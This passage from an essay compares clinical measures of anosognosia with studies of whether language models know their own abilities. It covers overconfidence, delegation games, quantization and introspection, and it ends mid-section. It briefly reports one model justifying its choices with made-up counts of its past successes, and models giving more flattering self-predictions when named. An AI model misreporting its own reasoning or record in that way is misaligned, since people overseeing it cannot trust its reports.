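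Clinicians use the Clinical Insight Rating Scale to rate how well a patient with dementia understands four things: the reason for the visit, their cognitive deficits, their difficulties in daily life, and whether their condition is getting worse. They score each item 0 for full insight, 1 for partial insight and 2 for none. For the AQ-D, the tester subtracts the patient's total from the informant's, so a positive score means that the informant reports more problems than the patient does.

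The VATA-m (Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for Motor Impairment) works in the same way, but uses pictures to help patients whose stroke has also impaired their language. The patient rates each action from 0 (no problem) to 3 (a severe problem). For the eight actions that use the arms, the difference between the two totals ranges from −24 to 24. Pacella and colleagues treat 3.3 to 8 as mild anosognosia, 8.1 to 16 as moderate and anything higher as severe. Their seven patients with anosognosia averaged 16, and their other patients with right-brain damage averaged 0.4.

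Two raters who both know a patient will still differ a little, so a small discrepancy between the patient's rating and an examiner's is not evidence of unawareness. Buchmann, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, used the disagreement between raters to set the cut-off for a related test, in which patients rate how well they can use everyday tools. Two experimenters rated the same ten patients, and their totals differed by −0.10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.64. The mean plus two standard deviations is 5.18, so Buchmann and colleagues diagnosed anosognosia only if the experimenter's total was more than 5 points above the patient's, out of a possible 39.

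For self-appraisal, Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, give a formula that other researchers have used with memory tests:

100 × (estimated score − actual score)/maximum score.

A patient who thinks he remembered 12 of 15 words but remembered only 3 has a discrepancy score of 60. This method compares his estimate with an objective score, but he has to judge his performance on a task he may never have seen before, which Cacciamani and colleagues point out can be difficult in itself.

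### How far the methods agree

Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used three of these methods on the same 27 patients. Twelve had Alzheimer's disease and 15 had mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that often precedes dementia. The first two methods were the Clinical Insight Rating Scale and the AQ-D. For the third, patients graded themselves on five cognitive tests from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers converted the real scores to the same scale and subtracted them from the patients' grades.

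| | Correlation with AQ-D | Correlation with clinician's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's rating | .61 | – |
| Self-appraisal: tests of frontal functions | .59 | .34 |
| Self-appraisal: drawing a figure from memory | .42 | .31 |
| Self-appraisal: recalling a word list | .36 | .34 |
| Self-appraisal: Stroop test of attention | .25 | .16 |
| Self-appraisal: recalling a story | .20 | .35 |

Only the correlations of .61 and .59 were significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The higher one partly reflects shared evidence, because the clinician interviews a carer and the AQ-D uses a carer's answers. With 27 patients, a correlation of .35 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to .64, so moderate agreement between the other methods is still possible. But in an earlier study of 92 patients with Alzheimer's disease, summarised by Tondelli and colleagues, clinicians' ratings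 also agreed with the informant questionnaire and not with self-appraisal.

Tondelli and colleagues nevertheless argue for a single underlying mechanism, because a worse score on any of the measures was associated with a smaller right hippocampus. Most of these associations passed only a lenient statistical threshold, and the area common to all seven measures was six voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan.

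Self-appraisal scores were also higher in patients who did worse on the test concerned. This is partly because the self-appraisal score is the patient's self-rating minus their test score. If every patient rated themselves 2 out of 4, those who scored 0 on the test would have a discrepancy of +2 and those who scored 4 would have −2, even though they had all given themselves the same rating.

*Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot, 2025) found even less overlap between methods in 117 people with the gene for Huntington's disease. Expert ratings identified 24 people as unaware, comparison with a relative's questionnaire identified 5, and comparison with cognitive tests 6. Thirty people met at least one criterion, so at most five met more than one. A physician and a neuropsychologist rated each participant, and both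 saw anosognosia in only six of the 24.

The two comparisons gave small numbers largely because of the cut-off. Van der Zwaan and colleagues required a discrepancy at least 1.96 standard deviations from the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of people will be that far from the average at each end, or about three people in 117, however unaware the group is. Buchmann's cut-off avoids this problem because it depends on how much raters disagree, not on how the other patients score.

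### Biased informants and misunderstood questions

An informant questionnaire measures the patient's awareness only if the informant is right. Cacciamani and colleagues warn that anxiety, depression, the burden of caring and the informant's personality can distort the answers. An exhausted wife might exaggerate her husband's lapses and make him look less aware than he is. Buchmann and colleagues chose not to use relatives for this reason, and because relatives may not know what the patient can do. They relied instead on experimenters, who had just tested the patients' use of tools but had not seen them at home.

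Informants can also notice too little. Tondelli's patients with mild cognitive impairment averaged −3.0 on the AQ-D, meaning they reported more problems than their carers did. They may have been worrying too much or noticing lapses that nobody else could see, and either would produce the same score.

In van der Zwaan's study, people who tended to cope by avoiding problems were more likely to be classified as having anosognosia. The researchers suspect that clinicians sometimes mistake avoidance for anosognosia, as can happen with denial.

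Some patients misunderstand the scale or give the same answer to everything. To detect this, Buchmann's test includes a check item from the VATA-m that asks whether the patient would have difficulty jumping over a lorry. Seven of the 58 patients answered it wrongly, and Buchmann and colleagues excluded them. Without the check, a patient who pointed to 0 on every page without understanding the questions would have seemed severely unaware. The exclusion may also remove a few patients who really believe they can do anything.

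### What an average discrepancy hides

A language model can take the self-appraisal test in almost the same form as a patient does. Suppose two models each predict their chance of success before every one of 100 tasks, then attempt the task, and each solves 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for tasks it goes on to solve | 80% | 90% |
| Prediction for tasks it goes on to fail | 80% | 70% |
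| Average prediction | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Discrepancy | +30 points | +30 points |
| Chance that a solved task had a higher prediction than a failed one (ties count half) | .50 | 1.00 |

The discrepancy scores are identical, but only Model B can tell the tasks apart. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1. Both models would accept every task, because every prediction is above 50%, and both would break even. If the user subtracts 30 points from each prediction, Model A's predictions all become 50%, which doesn't help the user choose between tasks. Model B's become 60% and 40%, so the user can give it only the tasks at 60% and earn $50.

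A discrepancy score therefore measures response bias, while the measure in the last row of the table captures metacognitive sensitivity. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that choose between solving a problem and handing it off. Every model tested attempted more problems than it could solve, but even a model that handed off the right number might hand off the wrong ones. The AQ-D has the same weakness, since a patient who overrates his memory and underrates his mood can have a total score of 0.

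### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both properties in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. In a separate run, the models wrote the programs. The researchers switched off written reasoning because a model that could use it might solve the task before making its prediction.

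Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Most models still gave higher predictions to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed, more often than chance. Newer and larger models did not generally do better, although Claude models improved on both measures from one version to the next.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. They saw the result of every job they accepted. They could not solve half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its choices and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose.

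Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, like the user who subtracts 30 points from Model B's predictions, and could then make better use of its existing ability to rank tasks. It had not become better at telling the tasks apart. All the models still predicted success rates above 50% after nine offers. Experience does not always correct patients' self-assessments either. Of Buchmann's 15 patients with left-brain damage and impaired tool use, one had anosognosia before the tests of tool use and three had it afterwards.

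The third experiment used 499 real software bugs that take many steps to fix. After each step, ten models estimated their chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so their predictions were less informative at the end than at the start. Models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

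*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also found that some agents predicted they would succeed on 77% of tasks but succeeded on only 22%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

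Step-by-step predictions of failure are hard to score fairly because, if long runs fail more often, a model can seem to foresee failure just by lowering its confidence with each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and the number of steps taken.

### Results from the models of 2026

Newer models are still overconfident, but to widely varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On one set of tasks, predictions exceeded results by 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

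The most difficult test comes from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling, all in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to shapes. Removing flawed questions and conjectures that were already settled left 87. The model predicted an average success rate of 61.7% on these and settled nine, or 10.3%.

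| Predicted chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The gap of 51 points is very large, but the predictions were still useful for ranking the conjectures. When a conjecture the model settled is paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher prediction about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with predictions of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

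The model selected conjectures that it predicted it could settle. Such a list will include many for which it overestimated its chances, so its predictions might be less inflated for an ordinary list. With only nine successes, the true figure for ranking could be anywhere from barely above chance to about 90%. The estimate is even less certain because several of the nine successes depended on the same argument.

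Recent models can err in either direction when they rate their own work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code, then estimate their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

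However, Opus 5 may not be any better at judging its work. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests, so its average estimate must have been about 85%. Opus 5 passed about 97%, so an estimate 10 points too low would be about 87%. The two models may therefore have given similar estimates, even though Opus 5 wrote much better programs. The same arithmetic affects patients' self-appraisal scores. The comparison is rough because the two experiments asked for the estimate at different points. But on one large program where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7% and 14.5% (the paper does not make clear which was which), both estimated about 70%.

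### A known score but no healthy earlier self

Comparing self-rated ability with performance carries over to language models better than the other clinical designs discussed so far. The tester can measure the model's performance directly instead of relying on an informant, such as a wife whose exhaustion may affect her ratings. The tester can also run each task many times from a fresh start and compare the model's prediction with its success rate.

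The model has to predict its success under the same conditions in which it is tested. If it predicts how well it will do without tools and then works with them, the prediction doesn't apply to the test. The tester could also include check items, such as asking for the model's chance of guessing a 20-digit number that a computer has just drawn at random, and its chance of copying a short word. If the model answers "80%" to both, it is not using the scale properly, and the tester should trust its other predictions no more than those of the patients who failed the question about the lorry.

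A positive discrepancy still supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a patient. Anosognosia is unawareness of something lost. One questionnaire that Cacciamani and colleagues describe asks how much the patient's abilities have changed in ten years. According to a leading theory, patients with Alzheimer's disease have a "petrified" view of themselves because they fail to update what they knew before the illness. A newly trained model has no decline to overlook, so if it predicts 80% and scores 50%, it is only overconfident, as healthy people can be.

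Researchers can cause a decline by damaging a model. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. They compared four models at the usual 16 bits per weight with versions at 8 and 4 bits, and asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits it used. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, but not in any consistent direction, and showing the models their own writing did not help.

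The network's hidden states contained information about its version. Using the hidden states after the first quantized layer, a simple classifier could identify the version with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with just under 40% for a classifier given only the text and 33% for chance. The researchers could train a model to report its version from these internal signals, but the skill did not transfer to other quantization methods.

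Izawa and colleagues use the original model as a healthy earlier self, a comparison that other tests lack. But they asked about the cause of the damage, not its effects. A stroke patient who cannot name the blocked artery does not have anosognosia if he knows that his arm won't move. A test closer to the clinical one would have the original and damaged versions predict their scores on the same tasks. If the score fell from 70% to 40% and the prediction stayed at 75%, the model would have failed to register the loss. A version that had done no tasks since the damage would have little basis for a lower prediction, so the tester should also repeat the test after showing it some of its failures.

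### Predicting another model's results

A model may predict its own performance by repeating what its training text says language models do well and badly, without knowing anything about its own abilities. Even good discrimination does not rule this out. Barkan's job offers, for instance, used only tasks that all the originally tested models had solved or all had failed, so a model could have chosen well from a general sense of what is hard for language models.

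A tester can check by having each model predict the other's results as well as its own. The numbers in this invented example are the chances that a solved task had a higher prediction than a failed one:

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | .75 | .65 |
| Model B | .60 | .70 |

Each model predicts its own results better than the other model does. The average advantage is (.75 + .70 − .65 − .60)/2 = .10. If Model A had scored .75 in both columns and Model B .65 in both, the advantage would be 0, and A would simply be better at judging tasks. A tester who looked only at A's predictions about itself could not tell these two cases apart, because A scores .75 in each.

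In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied this control to 12 model versions from six developers, using nine tests of behaviour and ability. Even when models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' results (.25) as with their own (.27). Questions about "capable AI agents in general" yielded predictions as accurate as those from questions about the model itself. Naming the model mostly made the answers more flattering, lowering predictions of harmful behaviour and raising predictions of ability.

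On the test of ability, models' predictions about themselves correlated at .43 with their accuracy across subjects, and their predictions about AI agents in general correlated at .40. The other models' average accuracy was a far better predictor, at .83. Models mostly do badly in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so this test could hardly have detected even excellent self-knowledge.

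*Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises the same difficulty for classifiers that use hidden states to predict whether an answer is right, since models that succeed on the same questions can hide any information a model has only about itself. Testers should therefore include enough tasks that one model solves and the other fails. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) used five models to predict five models' answers and found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own, but this too is weak evidence if the models tended to miss the same questions.

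The control also has to give both predictors the same information. A model's training data may contain less about a rival released after the training ended, and the model would then predict its own results better only because the data contained more about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this problem by training two models on identical records of how one of them behaves. That model was no better than the other at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers.

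The best evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack comes from a different task, explaining answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour in other cases, even when the other models were stronger. A model might therefore have some information about how it reached an answer and still be no better than an outsider at predicting which tasks it can do.

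## Awareness shown in choices or from an outside view

Most patients who deny a paralysis still stay in bed or in a wheelchair, as if they knew about it. A test that only compares what patients say with what they can do will miss this. Researchers have therefore looked for awareness in patients' choices, in their answers to questions about other people, and in their reactions to videos of themselves.

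Neuropsychologists use the term "implicit awareness" for knowledge that affects a patient's behaviour but that the patient does not report. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) reviews two studies of patients with anosognosia for paralysis. Six of seven patients showed implicit awareness in the first study, and five of twelve in the second. Patients in the first study had to complete sentences with unrelated words, and they were slower when the sentences concerned disability. Some patients show the reverse pattern, admitting that they are paralysed and then trying to stand up and walk.

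### One-handed and two-handed tasks

A person who knows that one of his arms is paralyzed will lift a tray by putting his good hand under the middle, while someone who thinks both arms work will grip one end and tip it over. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran turned this idea into the task choice method, in which a patient chooses between a job that needs one hand and a job that needs two. If he repeatedly chooses the two-handed job, this suggests that he is unaware of the paralysis.

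Patients' choices can suggest less awareness than their words do. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) describes a study of 17 patients with complete paralysis on one side. An interview found no anosognosia in any of them, but the task choice method found it in four. These four may have learned the right answer from doctors and relatives without applying it to what they did. They may also have preferred the two-handed jobs for another reason, such as finding them more interesting. A tester could check for this by offering pairs of one-handed jobs that differ in the same way.

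In *Anosognosia for plegia*, Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) asked 64 stroke patients for judgements instead of choices. The patients estimated how well they could currently do one-handed and two-handed tasks. The one-handed tasks help identify patients who seem aware of their paralysis only because they give low ratings to everything. Patients also explained how they would do the tasks they had overrated, attempted three two-handed tasks, and rated themselves again.

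Some patients did not notice when a movement failed. Others noticed but soon forgot, so they would have seemed aware if tested straight after the attempt but not if tested the next day. Some explained the two-handed tasks as if both hands worked. Others gave bizarre explanations, such as that the arm had a cold, which implied some knowledge of the problem.

### Questions about another person

Marcel and colleagues also asked patients how well the examiner could do each two-handed task if he were in their condition. Some patients who overrated themselves did not overrate the examiner. They could work out what the paralysis would prevent but did not apply this to themselves.

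Few patients in the study could have shown this pattern. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* reports that 12 of the 42 patients with right-brain damage had anosognosia for their paralysis. Simioni and colleagues report it in two of the 22 with left-brain damage.

Sahba Besharati and her co-workers tested the effect in a larger group in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022). They compared 17 patients with anosognosia for paralysis with 17 patients who also had right-brain damage but knew they were paralysed. In the first experiment, patients judged their own abilities from their own point of view and from someone else's. The patients with anosognosia were more aware of their paralysis when they took the other person's point of view. The change of viewpoint made no significant difference in the comparison group.

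In the second experiment, patients judged the abilities of a stooge who played another patient. Those with anosognosia were somewhat less accurate than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Viewpoint made no difference to these judgments, so the benefit of an outside view appeared only when patients judged themselves. With groups of 17, however, a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected.

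These results do not show why the outside view helps. A patient may store knowledge about his own body separately from general knowledge about paralysis. He may also find it easier to admit the truth when it seems to be about someone else, which would fit the motivated denial that McGlynn and Schacter distinguish from anosognosia.

The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* gives the example "The doctor says you cannot move your leg, what do you think?" A patient who agrees may have become aware of the paralysis or may just trust the doctor. The tester could tell these apart by asking the same question about the healthy leg. Marcel's question about the examiner avoids this problem because it does not mention paralysis.

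A tester can ask a language model both kinds of question, but the comparison is harder to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own results about equally well whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. A model can answer the general question from training text about other models, whereas Marcel's patients had to know what was wrong with them to say how the examiner would manage in their condition.

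### Video replay

In 2009, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient with severe anosognosia a video of herself failing to move her paralysed arm. She recognised the paralysis as soon as she saw the video, and she remained aware of it afterwards. The video gave her an outside view of her body and let her watch the failure after she had stopped trying to move.

Besharati and colleagues adapted the method for two more patients in 2015. One, who had recently had a stroke, watched videos over several sessions, first of the paralysed arm and later of the leg. The other, at a chronic stage, watched videos of themselves and of another person in a single session. Awareness improved in both patients. Besharati (2015) calls the results promising in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*.

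Three patients are too few to establish how often the treatment works, and patients often recover without treatment. In one study that Besharati and colleagues review, anosognosia affected 38% of 58 patients three days after a stroke, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. But spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain a change that occurs during a video, especially in the chronic patient. A stronger test would compare patients who watch themselves with patients who watch a neutral video for the same length of time.

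### Opt-out tests for language models

Animals cannot describe their confidence, so psychologists give them difficult memory or perception tasks and let them skip trials. If an animal mostly skips the trials it would have failed, it seems able to tell when it does not know. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this opt-out test for 17 language models to test their self-knowledge without relying on self-reports.

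In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as possible together. The model first sees the results of 50 earlier questions, which show how often the teammate is right. For each new question, the model either answers it or hands it to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model separately on all the questions, and so knew which ones it could answer.

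Suppose the model and the teammate each get half the questions right, and the teammate is equally likely to be right on any question. If the model hands questions over at random, the team scores 50%. If it answers every question it would get right and hands over the rest, the team scores 75%, because the teammate gets half of the remaining questions right.

A model could also play well by handing over questions that look difficult. To allow for this, Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing whatever other variables can explain. The calculation removed the effects of:

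- the question's topic, and either the type of answer it asked for or how difficult people had rated it
- its length and its share of characters that were not letters
- where the model gave access to its token probabilities, its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer

The game used science questions and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the highest correlation for any model on any set was about .30. A model's earlier success therefore explained at most about 9% (.30 squared) of the variation in its choices that the controls left unexplained.

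Earlier success is a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. For some models, Ackerman could instead use the entropy of the answer options in the earlier test. The correlation then reached nearly .50 for the best model, which accounts for about 25% of the remaining variation. This suggests that the models had some internal signal of uncertainty but made limited use of it.

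Only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, chose well enough for its team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams would have done better if the stronger player had answered everything.

### Choices compared with stated confidence

Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were. In most comparisons, these ratings followed the surface features of the question more closely than the models' choices did, and followed the entropy of their answers less closely. This supports judging awareness by choices, since a model's statements may reflect how hard a question sounds.

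However, other tendencies also affected the choices. OpenAI's models nearly always showed a significant bias towards answering, and some models strongly tended not to delegate, even to a teammate that had been right every time. Some models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Training can therefore give a model a response bias in its choices as well as in its statements.

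Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices with invented evidence. The game did not show it how many of the 50 earlier questions it had got right, but it claimed 11 and 32 at different times, and the number tended to fit its choice.

The contrast between words and actions is also weaker in a model. A patient can deny the paralysis in speech while choosing a task with his hands. In the Delegate Game, a model chooses by outputting a letter, so its choice and its confidence rating are both tokens from the same network. The opt-out test is useful because it sets a goal that depends on the model's knowledge, but it doesn't bypass what the model has learned to write.

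### Avoiding an unseen answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question from the earlier test without showing its original answer, tells it that answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then give a different answer.

Models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the model read that its response had been lost and that it should choose again. If *g* is the share of answers that changed in the game and *n* the share that changed in the neutral version, the score is

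(*g* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

A model that changed 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version would score (.60 − .20)/(1 − .20) = .50, roughly the best score any model achieved. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the games, reports that a more forceful request for a different answer also raised the share of changed answers, by 3.0 percentage points on science questions and 4.4 on factual ones.

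A model could change its answers without anticipating them. If it guessed at random, it would do no better than chance on the questions it first got wrong. If it picked an implausible option, it would seldom choose the option it had ranked second. If its choices became noisier, the entropy of its answers would rise. Ackerman could test these explanations in 12 models, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

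A model could still pass all three checks without knowing anything specific to itself, by treating "your answer was wrong" as a hint that the obvious answer is wrong and choosing the next most plausible one. A tester could check for this by using questions on which the model and a different model had disagreed, and telling the model that the other model's answer was wrong. A model that can anticipate its own answer should avoid it when told about its own error, and have less reason to avoid it when told about the other model's.

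Ackerman (2026) also acknowledges, in conference slides on the work, that the models might have learned facts about their own abilities during later stages of training. Newer models generally did better in both games, and none of those tested is newer than August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### Asking compressed models about compression

Izawa and colleagues found that models could not reliably report whether their weights had been compressed from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off.

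The researchers wrote 240 variants of each question and shuffled the order of the options, because a model may tend to pick option A regardless of its content. When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but the rate hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B.

Showing the models their own writing was the study's closest equivalent to video replay, and it did not help. Unlike Fotopoulou's patient, who could see an arm that did not move, a model reading its own answers usually had little useful evidence in front of it. A classifier that used the original model's hidden states, recorded as that model read the answers, did little better than chance overall, although it reached 48% on Gemma's 4-bit text.

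A classifier could identify the version almost perfectly from the network's internal state, even though all three versions received identical prompts. The classifier was at chance before the first compressed layer, and its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

### Training models to report compression

Izawa and colleagues next tried to teach the models to use these clues by training them on text, with limited success. When a model saw one answer and had to name the version that wrote it, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. When it saw answers from all three versions side by side, it picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but still confused the other two.

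Training on the internal clue worked much better. The researchers attached the same small set of extra weights to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model, gave all three identical prompts, and trained the extra weights so that each version would report its own number of bits. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on wordings left out of training. When the researchers repeated the procedure with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy never rose above chance. Since the prompts were identical, the trained models must have been using differences inside the network.

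The skill was narrow. The training used only GPTQ, a compression method that adjusts the weights to limit the damage from rounding. When compressed with two other methods, the trained 8-bit models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when GPTQ rounded the weights in groups of a different size. Adding a second method to the training did not teach the models to recognise compression in general.

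The trained models also became more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized, but this happened in the 16-bit versions too. They had learned which number to give for each of three familiar internal patterns, but not how to tell whether something was wrong.

### Whether compression caused a deficit

Anosognosia requires a deficit, and compression often caused very little. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The last column gives the largest loss from any method.

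| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits (GPTQ) | Change at 4 bits (GPTQ) | Largest loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 |

A self-report of no problems from an 8-bit GPTQ model is roughly accurate about its abilities, since the scores of 8-bit models had barely changed. The classifier could still recognise these models almost perfectly, so it was detecting the rounding rather than any loss of ability.

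The two largest losses suit a test of anosognosia much better. With the crudest method, which rounds each weight, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.1 to 25.8. But the main results average the models' reports over all the compression methods, which mixes badly damaged versions with nearly intact ones. On average, Qwen3-32B lost 15.7 points at 4 bits and its reports hardly changed, while Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points and reported quantization more often, so the reports evidently did not depend on how much performance a model lost. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes in some 4-bit models' reports to severe loss of performance, but this does not explain why Qwen3-8B, which lost the least, reported quantization more often.

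The questions were also about the cause of the damage, not its effects. Even the question about an anomaly covered only whether the model had been modified, and a modification can be harmless.

A better version of video replay would start with the badly damaged models. The tester would show each model several of its failed answers beside the correct ones, then ask it to estimate what it could still do. A comparison group would see another model's failures. If both groups lowered their estimates equally, the drop would reflect evidence that the questions were hard rather than awareness of their own faults.

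### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether language models can report on their internal states, an ability they usually call introspection. A correct report by itself is weak evidence of introspection, because a model may infer it from the prompt or from training text about language models.

Jack Lindsey provides some of the best-known evidence in favour. He added the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states, much as he did in his experiment with words inserted into a model's response, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of the runs. The model almost never claimed to detect an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

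Naming the concept is not enough, since adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread. The important part of the answer is the statement that something unusual is present. It has to come before the model writes the word, because after that the model could notice the word in its own text. Lindsey also checked that the added patterns did not make the model say yes to every question.

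Felix Binder and colleagues tested introspection by training models to predict features of their own answers to a question, such as the second letter. They trained other models on the same records of behaviour, and found that a model predicted itself better than another model did. This is a version of the other-model control. Both predictors had the same information, so the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. However, a model might work out its answer internally and then report the second letter. A person can do the same by saying a word silently, without any special knowledge of how their mind works.

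In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked open-weight models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's, so the answers could reflect shared knowledge of English rather than self-knowledge. The result applies to models without special training, whereas Binder's models had been trained to predict their own behaviour.

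Izawa and colleagues cite another finding by Song's group, in which models tried to report their own temperature setting. The models' answers depended on the prompt, and they judged their own temperature no better than another model's. For example, a model asked to write something wild might guess that its temperature was high because of the request. But temperature is especially hard to introspect on, because the program applies it after the network has scored the possible tokens, and the network can learn about it only from the resulting text.

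Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel extended the criticism in 2026. According to Izawa and colleagues' summary, they argue that one cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether it is introspecting or matching surface patterns. The objection is strongest when different internal states come with different prompts, because a model can then give the right report from the prompt alone.

### Changing the internal state while keeping the text the same

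To separate the two readings, an experimenter can change a model's internal state, keep every word in its context window the same, and check whether its report changes to match. If it does, the text alone cannot explain the report. Lindsey's injections meet this condition, and so does the training experiment by Izawa and colleagues, which also used three identical copies to test what happens when there is no internal difference to find. Ackerman's games do not meet it, because questions that make a model uncertain are also worded differently from questions it can answer easily. The partial correlations control only for the differences that Ackerman measured.

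A model can pass this control and still be unaware of a deficit, as the 8-bit models did when they reported their number of bits correctly. A test for awareness of a deficit would need two internal changes of similar size, one that damages an ability and one that leaves it intact. The model would read the same prompt after each change and predict how well it would do on the same tasks. If its prediction fell after both changes, it would be detecting a change. If its prediction fell only after the harmful change, it would have some information about the ability it had lost.

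## What makes a clinical test valid, and whether models meet the conditions

Clinicians usually have to infer a disorder from a test score, because they cannot switch a patient's brain damage on and off to see which answers change. Psychologists call a test valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them, and they look for several kinds of evidence of validity.

| Evidence | Mistake it helps to prevent |
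|---|---|
| Norms from healthy people | Treating a common result as a sign of illness |
| An independent criterion, such as a brain scan or a specialist's diagnosis | Choosing a cut-off that does not separate ill people from healthy ones |
| Agreement with other tests of the same thing | Treating a quirk of one test as a disorder |
| Dissociation from tests of other things | Diagnosing memory loss in someone who could not hear the questions |
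| A subject who has not studied the test | Treating practice as ability |

### Validating a dementia test

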